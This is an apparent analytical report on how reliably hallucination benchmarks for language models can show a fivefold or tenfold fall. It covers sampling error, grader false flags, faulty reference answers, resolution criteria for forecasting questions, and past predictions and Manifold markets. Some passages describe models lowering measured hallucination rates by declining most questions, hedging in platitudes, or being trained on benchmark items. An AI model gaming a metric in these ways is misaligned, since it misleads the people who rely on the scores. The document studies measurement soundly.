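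For the opening question, n is the number of questions not answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, at about 59% accuracy, does not correctly answer about 1,230 of the 3,000 questions, and it gives wrong answers to about 135 of those. A later model with the same accuracy and a rate of 2.2% would give 27 wrong answers, and the interval around the factor of 5 would be about 3.3 to 7.5. If the later model had 80% accuracy, a 2.2% rate would mean only 13 wrong answers, and the interval would widen to 2.9 to 8.7.

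HalluHard has the opposite advantage, because its rates are so high that a fivefold fall would still leave plenty of errors. But its 1,500 claims per domain are not independent, because each conversation supplies 15 of them, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappear in later answers. If claims from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative figure), 1,500 claims provide as much information as 625 independent ones. With that much information, a measured fall from 75% to 15% on the research questions would still put the factor of reduction between about 4.1 and 6.1.

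### Sampling error and the published figure

The choice of items doesn't directly affect a forecasting question that resolves on a published figure, because Artificial Analysis will run the next model on the same 3,000 questions. The interval of 3.3 to 7.5 shows how well a fivefold fall on those questions would generalize to similar ones. It is of little use for predicting whether the fall on this set will happen.

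Luck still affects the scores, because models don't give the same answer every time. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness to their answers, and puts each AA-Omniscience question to a model only once. Jackson and colleagues justify the single run with a trial in which they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. That figure must refer to a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question out of 6,000 moves the published score by more than 0.01 points. It is equivalent to less than half a point on the published scale.

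Half a point is negligible when comparing scores of 54 and 48, but it equals 15 questions out of 3,000, and the opening question allows only 27 wrong answers at 59% accuracy. At worst, if each wrong answer is random, a model that averages 30 wrong answers would get 27 or fewer in about a third of runs. The opening question also covers every model on the list, so if three such models (or three settings of one model) each got a run, the chance that at least one would get 27 or fewer is about 70%. For the same reason, the lowest rate on a long list is usually a little lower than that model's average, so using it as the baseline makes the required fall slightly harder to achieve.

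The results page also rounds to whole percentages, so a reported fall from 11% to 2% could be a factor of anything from 4.2 to 7.7.

### Testing the same items twice

The formula for the standard error assumes two separate samples. Usually both models face the same items, and difficult articles tend to trip up both. This makes the comparison more precise, because what distinguishes the models is the items on which only one of them fails. If the earlier model fails on b items that the later one gets right, and the later model fails on c items that the earlier one gets right, the standard error becomes

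SE = sqrt((b + c)/(x1 x2)).

With 14 errors before and 7 after, the result depends on how many errors the models share.

| Errors both models make | Only the earlier model | Only the later model | 95% interval for the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 7 | 0.8 to 5.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 0.98 to 4.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |

If the new model fixes seven errors and makes no new ones, the improvement is probably real, even though the totals alone wouldn't show it. The factor remains very uncertain.

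The paired calculation needs the results for each item, but leaderboards generally publish only totals. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a guide to Vectara's project, notes that Vectara hasn't released the dataset. Only Vectara could do the calculation on it, and only while it keeps the same articles. However, keeping the articles secret prevents developers from training their models on them. Such training might lower the rate on the benchmark and nowhere else.

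### False flags hide a fall

More items don't help if the grader is wrong. Suppose a grader catches a share s of real hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of sound answers. If the true rate is p, the published rate will be

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If a grader catches every hallucination but also flags 1% of sound answers, a true rate of 5% will read as about 6% (5% plus 1% of the remaining 95%). If the true rate then falls tenfold to 0.5%, it will read as about 1.5%, so the benchmark will show a fall of only a factor of 4. Even a model that never hallucinated would read as 1%, so the published rate could never fall by more than a factor of 6.

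Missed hallucinations are less of a problem if the grader always misses the same share. If it misses 20%, a fall from 5% to 0.5% is measured as a fall from 4% to 0.4%, which is still a factor of 10. But newer models may make subtler errors, which the grader misses more often. If it misses 20% of the old model's hallucinations and 60% of the new model's, a true fall from 5% to 2.5% is measured as a fall from 4% to 1%, a factor of 4 instead of 2.

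The best evidence on graders of summaries comes from *FaithBench*, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024). They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard and kept the 66 passages on which automatic graders disagreed most. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then marked the unsupported parts of the 660 summaries of those passages.

Bao and colleagues scored the graders by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a grader catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best grader, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.7%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%.

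Those scores understate how well graders perform in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked hard cases. On three other datasets, Tamber and colleagues measured scores between 64% and 77% for HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version, when it judged whole summaries. According to DEV.co, Vectara's leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, which may be better. But as models improve, the remaining hallucinations are likely to be the subtle ones, so FaithBench may predict graders' performance better at the end of a tenfold fall than at the start.

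The human annotators also struggled to agree. In the first round, when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it reached 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 when they also had to separate out questionable ones. The hallucination rate depends heavily on how borderline cases are treated. GPT-4o hallucinated in 39% of the FaithBench summaries if only clear and unwanted errors count, 52% if questionable cases are added, and 66% if harmless additions that are true but missing from the article count too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten by the strictest definition of an error and joint seventh by the broadest.

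Tamber and colleagues built a better grader, FaithJudge, in which a language model is given other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them, before it judges a summary. They tested it on a version of FaithBench with 75 articles and left out the borderline cases. With OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort as the grader, balanced accuracy reached 84%. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. Its ranking of ten models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking, with 6 of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard.

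That is a clear improvement, but 27 of 203 is still a false-flag rate of 13%. With those error rates, a true fall from 40% to 4% would be measured as a fall from 41% to 16%, a factor of about 2.5 instead of 10. The method also requires people to annotate summaries of every article first, which limits the benchmark's size.

Assuming a grader is more likely to flag a hallucinated answer than a sound one, its false-flag rate can't exceed the benchmark's published hallucination rate. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the full FaithJudge leaderboard, which includes other tasks besides the FaithBench summaries. FaithJudge therefore wrongly flagged at most 6.3% of that model's sound answers, far below the 13% on the hard cases. Likewise, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% on Vectara's leaderboard means that HHEM wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of that model's sound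 summaries. These are only upper limits, but if most of the 3.3% consists of false flags, the rate has almost no room left to fall.

For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims from ten answers. HalluHard's grader agreed with their joint verdict on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. With so few claims, the grader's true agreement could be between about 82% and 94%. If it wrongly flags 12% of sound claims, GPT-5.2 Thinking's measured rate of 53.8% could not fall below 12%, which limits the drop to a factor of about 4.5.

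### Wrong reference answers

On short-answer benchmarks, even a perfect grader marks a true answer wrong if the reference answer is false. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors. With web search, GPT-5 Thinking already gets 95.1% right. If true answers to the flawed questions are marked wrong, the remaining 4.9% can fall only to about 3%, a factor of 1.6, unless models learn the benchmark's mistakes.

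AA-Omniscience probably has a less obvious version of this problem. Keeping the questions that leading models get wrong also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers. Version 1.1 then dropped questions that had become too easy, and questions that nearly every model answers correctly rarely have wrong reference answers. If all the faulty questions remained after the cut from 6,000 questions to 3,000, their share doubled.

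A small share of wrong reference answers would be enough to decide the opening question. Suppose a model never states anything false, answers 60% of the 3,000 questions and declines the rest. If 1.5% of the reference answers to the questions it attempts are wrong, the grader will mark 27 of its 1,800 answers as incorrect, and its rate will be 2.2%. If 3% are wrong, as in SimpleQA, its rate will be 4.3%, and this truthful model will miss the threshold by a wide margin. Declining more questions would help a little, but even at the minimum accuracy of 45%, the model could meet the threshold only if no more than 2.6% of the reference answers to the questions it attempts were wrong.

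Gemini 4 Argon's 4% doesn't rule this out. At 48% accuracy, it would have about 62 wrong answers in some 1,500 attempts, which is consistent with a 3% error rate in the reference answers. Anyone forecasting a very low AA-Omniscience rate should therefore check a sample of the public questions on which the best models are marked wrong. If many of those answers are right, the probability of a yes should drop sharply, however fast the models are improving.

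### The largest factor each benchmark could show

The table below gives the largest fall that each benchmark could show if errors by the grader or in the reference answers wrongly mark 1% or 3% of sound answers as failures. The AA-Omniscience figures assume a truthful model that attempts 60% of the questions. The FACTS Grounding figures use an early top score of 83.6%. Lenz quotes that score with a margin of error of 1.8 points, which implies roughly 1,600 items.

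| Benchmark | Items | Grader | Rate left to reduce | Largest factor at 1% | Largest factor at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA with web search | 4,326 questions | Language model | 4.9% (GPT-5 Thinking) | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 questions | Language model | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Vectara's leaderboard | 7,731 articles | HHEM | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 3.3 | 1.1 |
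| FACTS Grounding | About 1,600 | Three language models | 16.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 16 | 5.5 |
| HalluHard without web search | 950 conversations | Language model with web search | 53.8% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | 54 | 18 |
| OpenAI's user-like prompts | Thousands of prompts | Language model with web access | 5.8% of responses (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | 5.8 | 1.9 |

At 1%, only FACTS Grounding and HalluHard could show a tenfold fall, and the FACTS Grounding baseline is old enough that current models probably have less room to improve. HalluHard has the most room, but it would need a considerably more accurate grader than the one Fan and colleagues tested.

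## Writing resolution criteria that survive until the deadline

The opening question depends on a figure that may not appear until December 2027, and the test could change before then. According to Artificial Analysis's published version history, the firm replaced the AA-Omniscience grader twice and the question set once in the benchmark's first year. If question sets change at random about once a year, this one has about a 30% chance of lasting the 14 months to the deadline. A single change is weak evidence for that rate, but anyone writing a question that runs this long should expect a new version and decide in advance how to handle it.

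### Which systems count

A question about "public" models needs to define "public". In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 as the first public model of its class. On 16 June it ranked Fable 5 first on a test of professional work, but noted that the model was "not currently available for use". That result would count if "public" means released, but not if it means available. The AA-Omniscience page also has a label for models without a publicly available API, the interface through which other software uses a model, so a listing there doesn't prove public access. A workable rule is that any paying customer must be able to use the model on the day its result appears.

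Some entries involve more than one model. In September 2026, the results page of Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which presumably means that Claude Opus 4.8 answers some requests in its place. If the criteria require "a single model", careful readers could disagree about whether this entry counts. Accepting every entry that customers can use in the same form is simpler.

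The criteria should also specify whether the model may search the web. In OpenAI's charts for long answers, the highest hallucination rate was 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it. If a question used 37.7% as its baseline and didn't mention search, 5.7% would count as a fall by a factor of 6.6, even though much of that could come from browsing rather than a better model. AA-Omniscience avoids this problem because Artificial Analysis runs it without tools.

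Reasoning settings can shift a baseline even more than they did for GPT-5.2 on HalluHard. On the results page of 4 March 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5 mini at 88% with minimal reasoning, 42% at the medium setting and 54% at the high one. Model names can also be ambiguous. The August release of GPT-4o had a rate of 59% and the November release 38%. In the data behind the page, two settings of Claude 4.5 Haiku share a name and differ only in their links. The resolution criteria therefore need to specify the baseline model's exact release and setting. They can reasonably allow any setting for the later model, since customers can choose the setting.

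### The metric, the minimum accuracy and the baseline

The criteria should give the formula for the hallucination rate, because the term is used for rates with different denominators. They should also set a minimum accuracy, because a model can lower its rate by declining to answer, and require the same entry to meet both thresholds. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1% and Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67%. A question that asked whether the lowest rate was below 5% and the highest accuracy was above 45% would have resolved as yes, although no model on the list met both conditions.

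The criteria should also require figures from the firm's own tests. The data behind the March page has a column for whether each figure is the developer's own claim. The entry is "false" for every model, but the column suggests that the firm may list such claims in future.

A frozen baseline is a number written into the question with its date, model, setting and benchmark version. Without one, people can argue about the starting point after they know the result. Jackson and colleagues gave two figures for Haiku at launch, 28% and 26%, which would put the threshold for a fivefold fall at 5.6% or 5.2%.

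Published figures for an old model can also change later. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Haiku's listed accuracy rose from 16% to 17.4%, GPT-5's (at the high setting) from 39% to 40.7%, and Grok 4's from 39% to 41.4%. Three old models are unlikely to have improved together, so a change in grading is the more likely cause. The firm replaced its grader sometime between January and June 2026. The three models' hallucination rates moved by about a point or less.

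A benchmark can drop the baseline model. When Vectara changed its test, it left out models it believed were no longer widely used, so nobody could look up their rates on the new test.

The criteria should state the target as a rate, such as "2.2% or lower", rather than as a factor that must be applied to a rounded baseline. Gemini 4 Carbon's listed 11% could be anything from 10.5% to 11.5%, so "a fivefold fall" could mean a fall to 2.1% or to 2.3%.

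### The benchmark version

Vectara's leaderboard shows why a question should specify the version of its benchmark. In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with 7,731, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). It also changed the prompt to limit each summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara reran many of the same models and found their hallucination rates "much higher than before". GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

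Vectara's announcement doesn't give those models' old rates, so this example assumes an old rate of 2% for GPT-5. Dividing 2% by the new rate of more than 10% gives a reduction factor below 0.2, which would suggest that hallucination had risen more than fivefold when only the test had changed. A fivefold fall from 2% would have required a rate of 0.4%, but the best model on the new articles started at 3.3%, so a yes that had seemed achievable would have become very unlikely on the day of the switch. A switch to easier articles could have produced a yes without any improvement in the models.

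Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, was a less drastic change. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that models had found too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. The corrections make it less likely that the share of faulty reference answers doubled, the worst case described earlier. The firm warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

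Dropping questions that nearly every model gets right has little effect on the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, because its denominator excludes correct answers, but it lowers accuracy a lot. The imaginary model from earlier got 600 of 1,000 questions right. If the firm drops 300 of those 600, the model's hallucination rate stays at 10%, but its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its net score from 56 to 37. The unchanged model would then miss a 45% accuracy floor. In practice, other changes to the questions can offset this. Fable 5.1's accuracy went from 67% on version 1 to 68% on version 1.1, and its hallucination rate from 73% to about 69% (worked out from its accuracy and net score).

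Gemini 4 Argon is harder to explain. A secondary compilation of benchmark results gave its hallucination rate as 15.1% on 8 October 2026. On 1 November, Artificial Analysis listed 4%, while other leading models had moved little. Dropping saturated questions can explain little of this, because it barely changes the rate. Corrected reference answers could explain it, but only if they helped Argon much more than Fable. If Argon's accuracy was 48% on both dates, its wrong answers fell by almost six percentage points, from 7.9% of all questions to 2.1%. Fable's fell by about two points.

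A change of grader can't explain the drop either, because the firm had used the same one since August. Argon may have run at a different reasoning setting, Google may have revised the model, or one of the two figures may be wrong. Neither the results page nor the methodology establishes which. Someone who asked on 8 October whether Argon's rate would fall threefold might have had to resolve the question as yes 24 days later without knowing whether the model had improved.

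### The source and an archived copy

The criteria should name the page that settles the question, and someone should keep dated copies of it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader in August, it applied the change to all published results, so the live page no longer showed the old results. Most models' scores on the firm's overall index barely changed, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

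In the imaginary question from November 2025, a fivefold fall from Haiku's 26% meant a listed rate of 5.2% or lower. The answer would have depended on the day somebody checked.

| Date | Version | Lowest rate in the page's summary | Model | 5.2% or lower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | 26% | Claude 4.5 Haiku | No |
| 4 March 2026 | 1 | 0% | Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus | Yes |
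| April 2026 | 1 | 17% | Grok 4.20 | No |
| 16 September 2026 | 1 | 1% | MiniCPM5-1B | Yes |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | 4% | Gemini 4 Argon | Yes |

None of the three "yes" answers is convincing. MiniCPM5-1B got its 1% by declining to answer almost every question, and Argon's 4% comes from a different set of questions.

The March result was almost certainly an error. The summary at the top of the page gave 0% for two older models, but neither appears in the page's accuracy or hallucination data. Jackson and colleagues had reported 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus in November. The summary most likely treated missing values as zeros. The lowest rate in the data was 24.7%, for Haiku without reasoning, a reduction by a factor of only about 1.1.

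A judge using the summary would have resolved the question as yes, but one using the data would have resolved it as no. The criteria should therefore rely on a model's full entry, not the summary. Requiring a minimum accuracy would also have prevented the dispute, because neither model had an accuracy figure.

Requiring a result to stay up for 30 days also helps, because it gives the firm time to correct a mistake. The zeros were gone from the April copy, but an error can last longer than 30 days.

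### Dates and rounding

A developer may release a model before the deadline, but its test result may not appear until afterwards. The firm usually has a reason to be quick, and it ranked Fable 5 within days of its release. But it doesn't publish results while persistent API failures affect them, so a longer delay is possible. It is better to apply the deadline to the result's publication date than to the model's release date, because everyone can check when a result was published. This also lets the question close on time, whereas using the release date would keep it open until somebody tests the last eligible model. A model released in late December may miss out, but forecasters can allow for the few weeks lost.

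The firm can also remeasure a model that existed before the question opened. If Argon's listed rate can fall from 15.1% to 4% in under a month without an explanation, so can another model's. The criteria can exclude such cases by requiring that the model be released after the baseline date.

The rounding rule matters because the target is so low. A rate of 2.4% would appear as 2% in the November summary and seem to meet the target. The data behind the March page had more than ten decimal places, so the criteria should use the unrounded value and specify which figure to use if none is available.

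### Three ways to handle a new version

If a new version replaces the old one before the deadline, the writer can run the old version again, convert the target to the new version, or annul the question.

Rerunning the old version is the most faithful option because the new model faces the same questions as the baseline model, but usually only the publisher can do it. Vectara keeps its articles secret, and Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions. An outsider could use those 600, but a model with Carbon's accuracy of 59% would leave only about 246 without a correct answer. A fall from 11% to 2.2% of those 246 would be a fall from 27 wrong answers to 5, and the 95% interval around the factor of 5 would run from about 2 to 12. Developers may also have trained their models on the published questions by then. Even the firm that ran the original test could repeat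 it exactly only if it still had access to the first grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it replaced after Google marked that model for retirement.

Converting the target requires models tested on both versions of the benchmark. The new target is the old one multiplied by the median ratio of new rate to old rate across these models. If the median is 1.5, a target of 2.2% becomes 3.3%. Publishers often test enough models for this. Vectara ran many previously tested models on the new articles, and Artificial Analysis charts net scores on both versions of AA-Omniscience, though a conversion would also need the hallucination rates.

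The conversion assumes that the new version affects all models in roughly the same way. Fable 5.1's two rates give a ratio of about 0.95, which would change the target from 2.2% to 2.1%. If Argon's first figure came from version 1, its ratio is 0.26, which would change the target to 0.6%. Fable's ratio is also weak evidence about rates near 2%, because Fable's rate is about 70%. The conversion should use models with low rates, but there are few of them. On 1 November the third-lowest rate on the list was 14%.

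Annulling the question is the easiest option and avoids a result that nobody trusts. But it introduces a bias, because publishers tend to replace tests when models become too good at them. Vectara changed its articles partly because the leading models' scores had clustered together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its overall index because models had saturated it. A question about a large fall is therefore more likely to be annulled if progress is fast, which is also when it is more likely to resolve yes.

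An example with made-up probabilities shows how large the bias can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast progress. If progress is fast, the rate falls far enough 70% of the time and the publisher replaces the test 80% of the time. If progress is slow, these figures are 5% and 40%. Within each case, assume that a replacement doesn't depend on whether the rate falls far enough. The probability of a sufficient fall is

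0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 24.5%.

Among the questions that avoid annulment, it is only

(0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 13%.

A forecaster who wants a good score should answer 13%, because an annulled question doesn't count toward the score. Readers will be too pessimistic if they take 13% as the probability that hallucination will fall.

The best order is to use the old version for as long as the publisher reports it, then convert the target if enough suitable models have been tested on both versions, and annul the question only if neither is possible.

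### Who settles disputes

No set of rules covers every case, so the criteria should name someone to decide the rest. In March 2026, that person would have had to decide whether a published rate of 0% was a mistake. The question's creator is a poor choice if they have made a forecast or a bet. The publisher is not much better, because it hasn't agreed to take part and might have to rule on its own error.

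For a question with a lot at stake, three people who have no forecast or money on the result can decide it by majority vote. For a question with less at stake, one judge and a substitute are enough. The question writer should name the judges at the start and set a time limit for their decision. Judges should be able to disregard an obvious error but not replace the metric with one they prefer, because forecasters would then have to predict the judges' preferences as well as the models' progress.

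### A complete question

> By 31 December 2027, will Artificial Analysis publish a hallucination rate of 2.2% or lower on AA-Omniscience v1.1 for a language model with at least 59% accuracy? The rate is incorrect answers divided by all responses not marked correct, and 2.2% is one-fifth of the fixed baseline of 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon, High, 1 November 2026). The model must be released after that date and be available to any paying customer when the result appears. It may use any reasoning setting but not web search. Both figures must come from the firm's own tests, appear in one entry, and stay up for 30 days or until v1.1 results stop. Unrounded values are used if available; otherwise, a published rate of 2% or lower counts. The question's creator archives the page monthly. The criteria stay the same if the graders change. If v1.1 results stop, each threshold is multiplied by the median ratio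 of new to v1.1 figures for at least five models with v1.1 rates below 20%. If there are fewer than five such models, the question is annulled. Three named judges with no stake in the outcome settle disputes within 14 days.

The 59% accuracy floor matches Carbon's accuracy, to stop developers from lowering the hallucination rate by giving up correct answers. It also excludes Argon, so Argon's unexplained 4% doesn't affect the result. However, a model with 58% accuracy and a 1% hallucination rate would not count, although many people would call it a success.

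The formula and the fixed baseline prevent arguments about which number has to fall and from what starting value. The release date excludes old models that are newly measured, and the access rule excludes models that the developer has withdrawn or keeps to itself. Allowing any reasoning setting gives each model several chances at a lucky run, but to write a narrower rule, the question writer would have to predict what developers will call their settings in 2027. The firm currently runs the test without search, but the ban on search would matter if the firm added a version with tools.

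Requiring both figures to come from one entry excludes blanks like those of March 2026, and the monthly copies preserve results that the firm later overwrites. The 30 days may run past the deadline, but the result must appear by 31 December. If the page shows only whole percentages, the criteria must be either slightly lenient or very strict. A displayed 2% can be as high as 2.5% before rounding, which is a fall from the baseline by a factor of 4.4, whereas accepting only a displayed 1% would require a fall by a factor of at least 7.3.

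Ignoring grader changes is a compromise. The three rates that could be compared between November and March hardly moved, but a rate of 2.2% at 59% accuracy is only 27 wrong answers, so a new grader that marked five more answers as wrong would raise it to 2.6%. Annulling the question whenever the grader changes would be worse, because the firm changed graders twice in one year.

The conversion applies to both thresholds because a new version can change accuracy more than the hallucination rate. Five models is a low number, but a higher one would probably lead to annulment because so few models have low rates. If a question meets the criteria for yes before a new version arrives, the yes stands, so annulment can remove only questions that are still open. This raises the share of yeses among scored questions and partly offsets the bias in the earlier example. A forecaster should therefore make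 separate estimates of the chances of an early yes, a new version and a failed conversion.

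## How earlier predictions and markets about hallucination turned out

People have been predicting an end to hallucination since at least 2023, but few specified a rate, a benchmark or a judge. Most of the well-known predictions failed if taken literally. Their failure is weak evidence against a fivefold fall, because the people who made them promised that hallucinations would more or less disappear.

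### Predictions by named people

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts the replies in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, wrote "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of language models, said he had offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and received no reply. Marcus later added that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still goes wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz does not mention any agreement on terms.

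Whether Suleyman was right by that 20% standard depends on the test. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a hallucination rate far below 20% on LongFact, on SimpleQA with web search and on OpenAI's user-like prompts, but far above 20% on HalluHard and AA-Omniscience, which were designed to be difficult. The date is ambiguous too, because "by 2025" could mean the start of that year, before GPT-5 existed, or the end of it. Marcus objected to the standard itself, because a source of medical information that is wrong one time in five is not much use.

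Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer prediction the same month during a visit to New Delhi. He said the hallucination problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these", the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, 2023). Nobody can judge the "better place" without a measure, but people were clearly still talking about hallucinations about two years later, when Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) on 4 June 2025.

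O'Brien also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said "This isn't fixable". She gave no deadline, so only a fix could settle the claim, by proving her wrong. She also predicted, more specifically, that models tuned to be right more often would still fail, probably in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) similarly said that AI tools may hallucinate less but that users still miss the errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. That is a journalist's impression, not a measurement, and it is compatible with a large fall in the hallucination rate.

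Royle (2024) reports in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that Raza Habib, co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, told a conference in April 2024 that hallucination could be solved. When pressed for a date, he said "Within a year", which meant by April 2025. He argued that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy quite well until training on human preferences undoes the match, so developers would only need to preserve something the model had already learned.

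If Habib meant that researchers would know how to do this by April 2025, his claim is hard to check. If he meant that models would reliably know when not to answer, it was wrong. In the November 2025 tests by Jackson and colleagues, about 56% of GPT-5's answers were false even though it had instructions to answer only if confident.

The boldest prediction is also the least well documented, because the only account of it comes from Hoffman's opponent, Marcus. In May 2025, Marcus told the news agency AFP that LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman had bet him "any amount of money" in 2023 that hallucinations would go away in three months. Marcus said he offered $100,000 and Hoffman wouldn't take the bet. If Hoffman did say this, he was wrong by any measure, but the outcome of a bet would have depended on the exact wording.

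Some predictions were too easy to get right. At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI" that year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and notes that GPT-5 didn't solve hallucinations. His prediction about hallucinations was correct, but it would also have been correct if the rate had fallen from 20% to 2%. Crovitz, who runs the news-rating company NewsGuard, predicted that models would "begin to stop" hallucinating in 2024, which almost any improvement would satisfy. His colleagues had found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard spread falsehoods from a sample of news topics 80% to 98% of the time. That figure could have served as a baseline, but he didn't say how far it would fall.

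### What Manifold's traders expected

Traders on Manifold have to put a probability on similarly loose wording. One question is whether hallucinations will be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2028. It links to O'Brien's article and asks how true Bender's remark will turn out to be. Another question had the same wording but a deadline of the end of 2025.

Two other questions are similar. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* is based on one of about 30 forecasts in Carlini's *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024). "SOTA" means state of the art. An invented book in a citation counts as a hallucination, but an ordinary mistake doesn't, and "regularly" means often enough that "it matters". The person judging the question will use good hallucination benchmarks if there are any, and otherwise the general view among researchers.

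*AI honesty #1* is a Manifold market on whether AI will have stopped producing "random nonsense" by 2027. Its creator uses the phrase for absurd statements and blatant errors about the conversation itself, such as claiming users said something they never said. It resolves yes if the creator's "subjective impression" is that models basically no longer do this, or if models do very well on a reasonable benchmark for it.

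| Outcome | Date of price | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the end of 2025 | May 2025 | 5% |
| Fixed by the end of 2028 | November 2024 | 58% |
| Fixed by the end of 2028 | April 2025 | 49% |
| Fixed by the end of 2028 | May 2025 | 50% |
| Fixed by the end of 2028 | December 2025 | 45% |
| Fixed by the end of 2028 | February 2026 | 40% |
| No longer regular on 1 January 2027 (Carlini's question) | April 2025 | 39% |
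| No longer regular on 1 January 2030 (Carlini's question) | April 2025 | 58% |
| No more "random nonsense" by 2027 | March 2026 | 40% |

The question for 2025 almost certainly resolved as no. If its creator had decided that the problem was fixed, the price for 2028 would have risen close to 100%, but it was 40% in February 2026. Assuming the 2025 question resolved as no, the 5% forecast from May 2025 has a Brier score of 0.0025. That score is excellent, but the forecast was fairly easy because only seven months were left and there was no sign of a fix.

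Much of the fall from 58% to 40% could have happened without anyone changing their mind about the pace of progress, because less time remained before the deadline. If a fix is equally likely in every month, a 58% chance over the roughly 49 months from November 2024 becomes about 45% over the 34 months that remained in February 2026. That leaves only about 5 of the 18 points to explain. The price also rests on little trading. Between those two dates, the number of traders on Manifold rose from 224 to 251.

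Prices on different questions are roughly consistent. In May 2025, a fix by the end of 2028 was priced at 50%, while "It won't be" was at 53% on Manifold's *By the year 2028, how will the Hallucination Problem have been solved*. The most popular method on that question, at 15%, was giving models access to the internet and databases of scientific papers. The 50% price for 2028 also lies between the prices for 2027 and 2030 on Carlini's question, but his question had only six traders, so the agreement may be luck.

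In March 2026, AI honesty #1 traded at the same price as the 2028 question had a month earlier, although its deadline is much closer. The likely reason is that its target is easier. The creator wanted human-level performance on errors about the conversation, and a model can invent a citation without making that kind of error. Nobody in the discussion had measured how often people make errors about a conversation, and traders disagreed about it. One said that people say red and mean blue often enough that his house painter had confirmed the colours with him three times.

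### Is "99% fewer hallucinations" a fix?

The creator of the 2028 question planned to use his own judgement unless somebody proposed a clear metric. When a trader asked him how serious GPT-4's hallucinations were, he said "medium-small", and the trader switched to yes, reasoning that models would improve enough to satisfy him. The 58% on Manifold in November 2024 was therefore partly a forecast of one person's opinion, but the creator has said that he doesn't bet on the question and would talk to the traders before resolving it yes early.

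The market creator's first rule was strict: he would resolve as no if he could copy a prompt from somewhere and get a hallucination from an ordinary factual question. A trader called AdamK objected that people would keep finding such prompts long after models had stopped failing in normal use, and suggested resolving as yes if OpenAI reported that its latest model hallucinated 99% less often than GPT-4, on internal tests or good public ones. The creator agreed that this would essentially solve the problem, and in the same comment proposed accepting a reputable article that reported a reduction of 95% or more.

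Those two numbers are far apart, because a 95% reduction is a factor of 20 and a 99% reduction is a factor of 100. Neither number was in the question's description in February 2026, so it is unclear whether the creator has to follow them. They also conflict with his first rule, since a model could hallucinate 100 times less often than GPT-4 and still fail on a prompt that he copied.

The argument for accepting a developer's claim is that the developer has the most data, and that a hundredfold fall would be too large to attribute to a flattering choice of prompts. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its internal tests, and a 95% claim would be fairly easy to assemble. Four successive reductions of 52.5%, the figure OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.5 Instant, would leave about 5% of the original rate. A journalist could combine them and report a 95% fall, even if OpenAI had used different prompts each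 time.

Another trader, brubsby, objected that developers could make hallucinations seem to disappear without making models more accurate. A model might refuse to answer anything unfamiliar, or answer in platitudes too vague to be false. The creator has said he will accept honest expressions of uncertainty but not a model that hedges every statement.

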